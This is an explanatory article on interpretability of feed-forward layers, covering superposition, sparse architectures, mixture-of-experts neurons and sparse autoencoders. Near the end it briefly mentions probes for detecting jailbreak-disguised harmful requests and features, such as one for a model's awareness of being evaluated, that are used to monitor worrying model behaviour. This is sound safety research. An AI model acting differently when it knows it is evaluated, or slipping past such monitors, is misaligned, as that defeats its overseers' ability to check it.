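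A neuron can also respond to unrelated things because the layer's calculation combines them. For example, the product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a layer can multiply two numbers by using some neurons that read x + y and others that read x − y. A neuron that reads x + y activates when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic even though the layer has only two inputs and may have more neurons than inputs.

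A model could also use a code that builds meaning from combinations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a code that has one vector for each word and one for each role, such as subject or object. The code multiplies every entry of a word's vector by every entry of its role's vector, then adds together the grids of products from all the words. This distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" without a separate direction for every pairing of word and role. A single coordinate of such a code can respond to many different pairings.

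The team fitted codes of this kind to the representations of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and the models behaved much the same when the fitted vectors replaced the originals. They also moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that some representations have this structure, but the study examined whole vectors, so it doesn't show how many polysemantic feed-forward neurons the structure explains.

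Polysemanticity can also be an accident of training. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, studied small networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Even then, random starting weights can push two features towards the same neuron, and training pressures such as noise or a penalty on activations can keep them there. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron.

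*Signal in the Noise* gives evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation. It found pairs of seemingly unrelated features that interfered with each other in two small models, and used them to design interventions that changed the predictions of larger Llama and Gemma models in the expected way. Chance alone wouldn't produce the same pairs in different models. However, the result fits both superposition, in which the data's statistics influence which features share neurons, and the possibility that the features are related in a way people overlook.

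The neuron may have learned one general pattern that looks like several unrelated ones. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" can seem to have two meanings because it activates on both river banks and savings banks. In harder cases, the shared pattern may be a statistical regularity or a concept that the researcher doesn't know. The neuron would then seem polysemantic only because the researcher's description missed the pattern.

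### How to tell the explanations apart

Four of these explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | More features than neurons? | Do the features interfere when they occur together? | Same groupings after retraining from new random weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Yes | Partly, because features that rarely co-occur tend to share |
| Features not aligned with neurons | No | No | Not expected |
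| Accident of training | Not needed | Yes | No |
| One general pattern | No | No, the neuron treats them as one | Yes |

The first column is the hardest to test because nobody has a full list of a language model's features. Dictionary learning produces long lists of candidates, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it can find interpretable features even without superposition. A long list is therefore not enough; the features would also have to be distinct, recoverable from the same activations and used by the model.

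Interference is easier to test. Researchers could write texts that contain two features that share neurons but almost never occur together. Under superposition, the model should represent each feature less accurately than when it appears alone, just as red and green came back at half strength.

In the comparison of five GPT-2 models described earlier, few neurons recurred across models, and those that did mostly had one clear meaning. This is some evidence against the idea that most polysemantic neurons each detect one general pattern, since more of them should then have recurred, unless different models divide up the same patterns differently. The result fits both superposition and accident. Training the same model with wider layers could help distinguish them, because accidental sharing should continue even after the layer has more neurons than features.

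Ablating a single neuron could test whether its triggers share a general pattern. If they do, the neuron's output should improve the model's predictions in all of those contexts. Under superposition, the output should improve predictions in some contexts and interfere in others, where other neurons have to cancel it. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

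## Can a model be built so that its neurons are easier to read?

Superposition helps a network only under some conditions, so a different architecture might discourage it. Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Softmax Linear Units* by replacing the activation function in the feed-forward layers.

### Making neurons compete

GELU is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or **SoLU**, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the layer's neurons:

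SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax multiplies each neuron's input by a share between 0 and 1. Because the shares add up to 1, neurons with large inputs suppress the others. With four neurons:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A feature on a single neuron keeps almost all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of it. Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons.

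On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it hurt performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU, to rescale the hidden vector to a standard spread, removed this loss in performance. At every size up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its own size.

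Some of the authors rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five matching ordinary models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones passed, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

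The normalisation step also gives features a place to hide. Multiplying a whole vector by a constant doesn't change its normalised version, so the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

SoLU greatly weakens a feature spread over many neurons, but the normalisation that follows scales it back up if no stronger feature is present. The raters saw only the activations before normalisation. One author did an unblinded check of about a thousand passages for one neuron, which responds to "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation than before it.

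The team took these results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance recovered once the model could again store features across neurons. They later lost confidence in their rating method, because a neuron whose strong activations are clean can still be polysemantic at weaker ones, a particular risk when the architecture pushes strong activations to be clean.

### Setting most weights to zero

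A second approach restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while keeping almost all weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

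When most of a model's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it when every other component was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models with the same overall prediction error.

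The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing quote.

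The team also tested a prediction based on another circuit. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips handle scattered zeros badly. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and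 used the maps to make the matching change in the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

The small circuits may not show what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Circuits were again smaller in the sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". With so many components to choose from, deciding which to delete can create a behaviour the model never had.

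Drori also found circuits that solved a real task in the wrong way. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original study but may have made them less faithful. The results cast doubt on the search method and leave open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

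Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without searching for circuits. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it didn't.

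Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If the weight is restored only on tokens where the rule applies, the loss rises by 0.002 instead, so those tokens account for 80% of the effect. If it is restored only on the other tokens, the loss rises by 0.009, so they account for 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

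In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a reliable short description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, although most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no such description.

### Letting only a few neurons activate

SoLU's weakness was that suppressed activations were small but not zero, so a later step could amplify them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, removed them completely:

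MLP(x) = W_out · TopK(ReLU(W_in · x))

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. The main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer can be active for any token.

The test used 100 random neurons. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most, then used that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Ten of the 20 did, so guessing would score 0.5.

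| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same prediction error. Its relative advantage is much larger when measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The sparse model is 0.366 above that level, and the dense model is 0.105 above it. Extra width explains only a small part of the gain. The ten activating passages were more likely to show strong activations but also included weaker ones, so the test is somewhat harder than one that uses only the strongest.

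Small groups of neurons could also reproduce single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, the team reached the same level with at most 50 neurons. They found these circuits by zeroing everything else, so Drori's concern applies too. Removing only those 11 neurons cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth.

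Korznikov and colleagues then used the model to test the superposition account from the previous section. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 in the smaller layer. One neuron in the smaller layer combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and the words that follow "they". This shows directly that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a layer trained on language. It doesn't show that ordinary models become polysemantic in the same way, because the researchers supplied the larger set of features.

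The extra width needed seems manageable at this scale. Across 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error. Matching a dense model, with no limit on active neurons, took eight times as many neurons. But all the models were tiny and trained only on children's stories, which rarely involve abstract concepts or require much knowledge of the world.

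### Are neurons in mixture-of-experts models cleaner?

Many large models are already sparse, for the sake of efficiency. A mixture-of-experts layer consists of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where E₁(x) is the first expert's output and g₁ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts it doesn't pick. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, and eight of the experts process each token.

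*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that using a smaller share of the experts at a time made representations in small artificial models more monosemantic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts language models and six dense ones. It used sparse probing, predicting each of 58 concepts from between 1 and 64 neurons. The concepts included parts of speech, elements of code and LaTeX, and simple token properties, such as containing a digit.

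Probes that used a single neuron often reached near-perfect F1 scores on the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse on the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher.

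However, two choices in the study's design favour mixture-of-experts models. First, the probes for each expert used only the tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to both numbers and French words, but its expert never receives French. The neuron would detect numbers perfectly on the tokens it receives, but would get a lower score in a dense layer, where it would also receive French. Leaving out the other tokens is reasonable for describing what the neuron does in the model, since an expert that isn't picked outputs nothing, but it means the high score depends on the router as well as the neuron.

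This filter can also inflate scores by changing the mix of positive and negative examples. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the two before applying the filter, but not afterwards. A probe that always predicts "positive" has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced sample, but 0.95 if 90% of an expert's tokens are positive.

The second choice was to report only the best result for each concept. In a dense model, this means the best of a few dozen layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, it means the best of hundreds or thousands of experts:

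| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates per concept | Average tokens per candidate, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | about 310 |

If each candidate had a 1% chance of a very high score by luck, at least one of 32 candidates would get one 28% of the time, and at least one of 1,024 almost always would. Smaller samples also make lucky scores more likely. The sparsest models have the most candidates and the fewest tokens for each, so these effects could also produce much of the trend with routing sparsity. The OLMo comparison controls for total parameters but has the same problem.

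The conclusion may still be right, and it agrees with the toy models. A fairer test would include all tokens, counting an expert's neurons as zero whenever the router doesn't select it. It would also choose the best expert on one set of texts and score it on another. Finally, it would divide the dense layers into random blocks of neurons so that both kinds of model have the same number of candidates.

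### Is a whole expert a better unit than a neuron?

Herbst and colleagues argue that researchers can skip neurons and describe whole experts. They gave a language model 20 passages where an expert's output was largest, along with the tokens the expert promoted, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then tested whether the label could distinguish new passages where that expert's output was high from passages where other experts' outputs were high. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. The labels tended to describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects.

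These labels have the same weakness as descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations. Some also failed outright. One expert's label mentioned verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also responded before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The label matched only one in ten of the expert's test passages.

To check the labels against the model's behaviour, the team wrote prompts that should activate a particular OLMoE expert and lead it to promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random. The test is good evidence that the labels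 predict routing, but weaker evidence that they describe what an expert contributes.

The claim about narrow tasks also rests on a measurement that partly guarantees its result. The team grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they took as a sign of narrow specialisation. But splitting clusters into smaller ones never reduces this measure and usually raises it.

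Two other studies question whether each expert has a single role. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert handles several unrelated "micro-domains", so that experts are polysemantic much as neurons are. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the choice of expert follows the geometry of the hidden states, which may not match a subject people would recognise.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the layer's output on texts from one domain, such as medicine or code:

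importance = ‖w‖ · √(Σ (p · a)²), summed over all tokens

Here a is the neuron's activation, p is the weight the router gives its expert, and ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. For each domain, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

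Part of this overlap could arise because texts on one subject keep using the same experts. To check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap they would get by keeping the number of neurons from each expert but choosing them at random. The real overlap within a domain was 22–40 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. So texts in the same domain also tend to share important neurons within the experts they use.

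Neurons selected for only one domain were still concentrated in certain experts, with 13–23% of experts holding 66–83% of these neurons, depending on the model. The router tended to send these experts more text from that domain, but most of them served other domains too. This would explain why some researchers find experts that are used more for certain subjects while others see no clear division between experts.

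The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues also reject the idea that experts correspond to broad domains, and Zhou and colleagues measured importance, which doesn't show whether a neuron has a single meaning. But a label for a whole expert can miss changes inside it. Rankings of experts by importance had a typical correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMoE's pre-training, compared with 0.94 for rankings of neurons. From the first checkpoint to the last, the correlation for neurons was 0.34.

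Removing parts of a model is a practical way to compare neurons with whole experts, and neither is consistently the better unit to remove. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, its average score on 11 tasks fell from 74.7 to 71.9 with their better method. Removing a quarter of the experts instead lowered it to 69.0. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where they removed half, the score fell less when they removed experts (from 78.5 to 60.8) than when they removed neurons (to 52.7).

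## How does dictionary learning find features in a feed-forward layer?

Researchers can look for features in an ordinary model after it has been trained, instead of training a model to have clearer neurons. Anthropic turned to this approach after failing to get clearer neurons by changing the architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, even though this leaves no room for superposition.

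Training can favor polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, because they can lower the model's loss. For example, a model might have a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. This argument is weaker for a very wide layer, like those of the Sparse Transformer, because it has more neurons to divide among the features.

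### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record an activation vector h for each token, and train the autoencoder to rebuild h in two steps:

1. The **encoder** computes a long list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e).
2. The **decoder** turns the list back into an activation vector, ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_d.

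Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than neurons can rebuild the same vector in many ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild h exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third direction alone rebuilds h exactly with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours describing h with one feature that spans both neurons.

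The penalty also distorts the result. With only the third feature active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations:

f = TopK(W_e(h − b_d))

This top-k version also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, but it uses the same number for every token, however little information the token's activations contain. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) let the number vary between tokens, and rebuilt activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than the top-k version did with the same average number of active features.

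### A test on one feed-forward layer

Bricken and colleagues began with the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer because these had blocked the analysis of even a one-layer transformer, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is also easy to calculate by multiplying its direction by the down projection and then by the unembedding matrix.

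Their model had 512 neurons and a ReLU activation function. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once in a million. The team left both groups out of its overall statistics.

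One of the features responds to Arabic script. The team chose it partly because a program can recognise the script from its character codes, which allowed them to test the feature on millions of tokens:

- **Specificity.** Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share is 25% for the weakest activations and 98% for activations above 5.
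- **Sensitivity.** The feature misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature activates. Its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how likely the text is to be Arabic.
- **Downstream effect.** The feature raises the logits of Arabic characters. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model generate text that fitted the feature's description.
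- **No matching neuron.** Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and it had just one such example. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1.

The third test is the most informative because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the rest of the model uses the activations. Nothing in that training would make a direction's effects on the output match the text that activates it.

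These hand-picked features could be exceptions, so one author also rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, to avoid the weakness of the earlier SoLU ratings. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. In an automated test, Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to judge which tokens it promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

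The difference is large, but it comes from an unusual model. The model has only 512 neurons to handle English, code and many other languages, so each neuron probably has more unrelated functions than a neuron in a larger model.

### Splitting: how many features are there?

Readable features could reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. Training the model therefore gives its activations structure that the text alone doesn't explain. It is harder to show that a particular dictionary lists the features the model uses.

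One difficulty is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, an effect the team calls **feature splitting**. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the team had not expected.

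Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster of similar features with one broader feature. If so, it is harmless for a larger dictionary to split the broader feature into narrower ones, and researchers can choose the level of detail they need. But Bricken and colleagues also allow that some features form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

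The sparsity penalty can also cause splitting. One of the larger dictionaries had over 100 features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, but the penalty would still favor a feature that combines them, because one feature is then active instead of two. Bricken and colleagues think the combined features are at least partly real, because they allow better predictions of which nouns follow "the" in a physics text than adding the tokens that follow "the" to the tokens common in physics would.

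### Absorption: features with hidden exceptions

A more serious problem arises when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead and also supplied the first-letter information.

This follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1. The token "short" then has the activation s + w.

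| Dictionary | Active features on "short" | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions s and w | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| s for other S words, (s + w)/√2 for "short" | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has a lower loss, but its "starts with S" feature has an exception that a reader couldn't predict from its description. Chanin and colleagues call this **feature absorption**. To check that the "short" feature had absorbed the first letter, they ablated the feature, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

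Unlike harmless splitting, absorption leaves scattered gaps in what a feature detects. When another dictionary split the letter L into uppercase and lowercase features, the two together covered the letter, so a researcher could use both. For absorption, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. A feature for deceptive behaviour with gaps like these would be unreliable for detecting deception, even if it never activated on anything else.

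Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including top-k ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also found it in an autoencoder trained on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only alongside another. A dictionary can therefore describe a model's features incorrectly even if the model stores them as sparse directions, as the theory assumes.

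### Do different runs find the same features?

To test whether features recur across training runs, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers trained from different random weights. The Arabic feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. For a typical feature, the best match had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron. This is good evidence that many features aren't artifacts of a single training run. The comparison with neurons is uneven, though, because each feature had 4,096 candidates for its best match and each neuron had only 512.

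Half of the features had a match weaker than 0.72, and we can't tell from the comparison whether the models or the dictionaries differed. Later work suggests that the dictionaries did. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two autoencoders that behave similarly may still have learned different features. Features that recur across runs are therefore more likely to belong to the model, while the others may reflect one of several equally good ways to divide up the activations.

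### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues put the rebuilt activations into their model, the 4,096-feature dictionary preserved 79% of the feed-forward layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The rest could come from rarer features, since they kept finding more of these with larger dictionaries, or from structure that isn't made up of sparse directions.

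Such percentages can also understate what the autoencoder misses, because they compare it with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor substitute scores well. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4's residual stream, and it scored 98.2% by this measure. But with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

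### The move to the residual stream

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They switched from the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer to the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions, so training the dictionary takes less compute. They also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, so that no single layer's activations show the whole feature. The residual stream adds these layers' contributions together.

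In the largest of three trained dictionaries, nearly two-thirds of the features were "dead", meaning that they didn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | about 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | about 65% | 11 |

Many of the features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team fixed this feature's activation at a high value, Claude reported an error in correct code. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value, Claude ignored a real error and gave the output that the code would have produced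 without the error.

These features were not just copies of neurons. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London boroughs, though Claude could name them all. A concept generally needed to appear often enough in the training data to get its own feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Other features can together represent a concept that lacks its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

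The move to the residual stream made feed-forward layers harder to explain. Because the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, a feature there describes a state, such as "this code contains an error", without showing which layers detected the error or how. Features in a layer's hidden activations are closer to the computation, because the down projection determines exactly what each one writes. But even those features don't explain how the layer computed them from its input. Transcoders, which are trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, are meant to explain that step.

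### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

Because nobody has a list of a model's true features, some researchers began to judge dictionaries by whether they help with practical tasks. In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and to study their basic science. In March 2025, it announced that it was giving this research a lower priority.

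Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained the decision in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks not in the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that uses every coordinate of the residual stream. They expected a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

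The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

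In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of probe, then chose again with probes on autoencoder features added to the options. Adding the autoencoder probes slightly lowered average performance on new data and brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Autoencoder probes also failed to beat ordinary ones when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training ones. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

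The results were similar for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

Most of these tests concern concepts that researchers already know and can label, which suits probes. The main argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. They may also help when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the features had worked. But they did only a few case studies, and they cautioned that the results didn't show probes to be less useful in general.

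Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour. Using theirs, they found that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. They fixed this before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose problems in datasets, so it isn't clear that such discoveries require a dictionary. Smith and colleagues also point to Matryoshka autoencoders, a technical improvement that seems to have substantially reduced absorption.

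Anthropic still uses the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers take transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important active features, such as one for the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They then use those features to monitor other transcripts. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words.

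To reduce this load, a group in Anthropic's fellows programme trained an autoencoder on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. They tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations from a conversation in which an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The new autoencoder's most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. A language model chose the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but picking out the right turn from ten was less accurate with them than with the ordinary features (74% compared with 95%). The comparison doesn't answer the objection that simpler methods might do as well, because both options are sparse autoencoders.

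## How are features used to trace what feed-forward layers compute?

To explain how a feed-forward layer turns its input into its output, researchers could train one sparse autoencoder on the input and another on the output. They would still have to work out how the first set of features produces the second, which is hard because each connection between features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

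The three-neuron layer from the first section shows why testing one input isn't enough. At the input (1, 0.5), raising the first input coordinate by 0.1 raises the first output coordinate by 0.1, because neuron C is active. At (0, 0.5), where B is active and C is not, the same change lowers the first output coordinate by 0.2. The strength and even the sign of the connection depend on which neurons are active.

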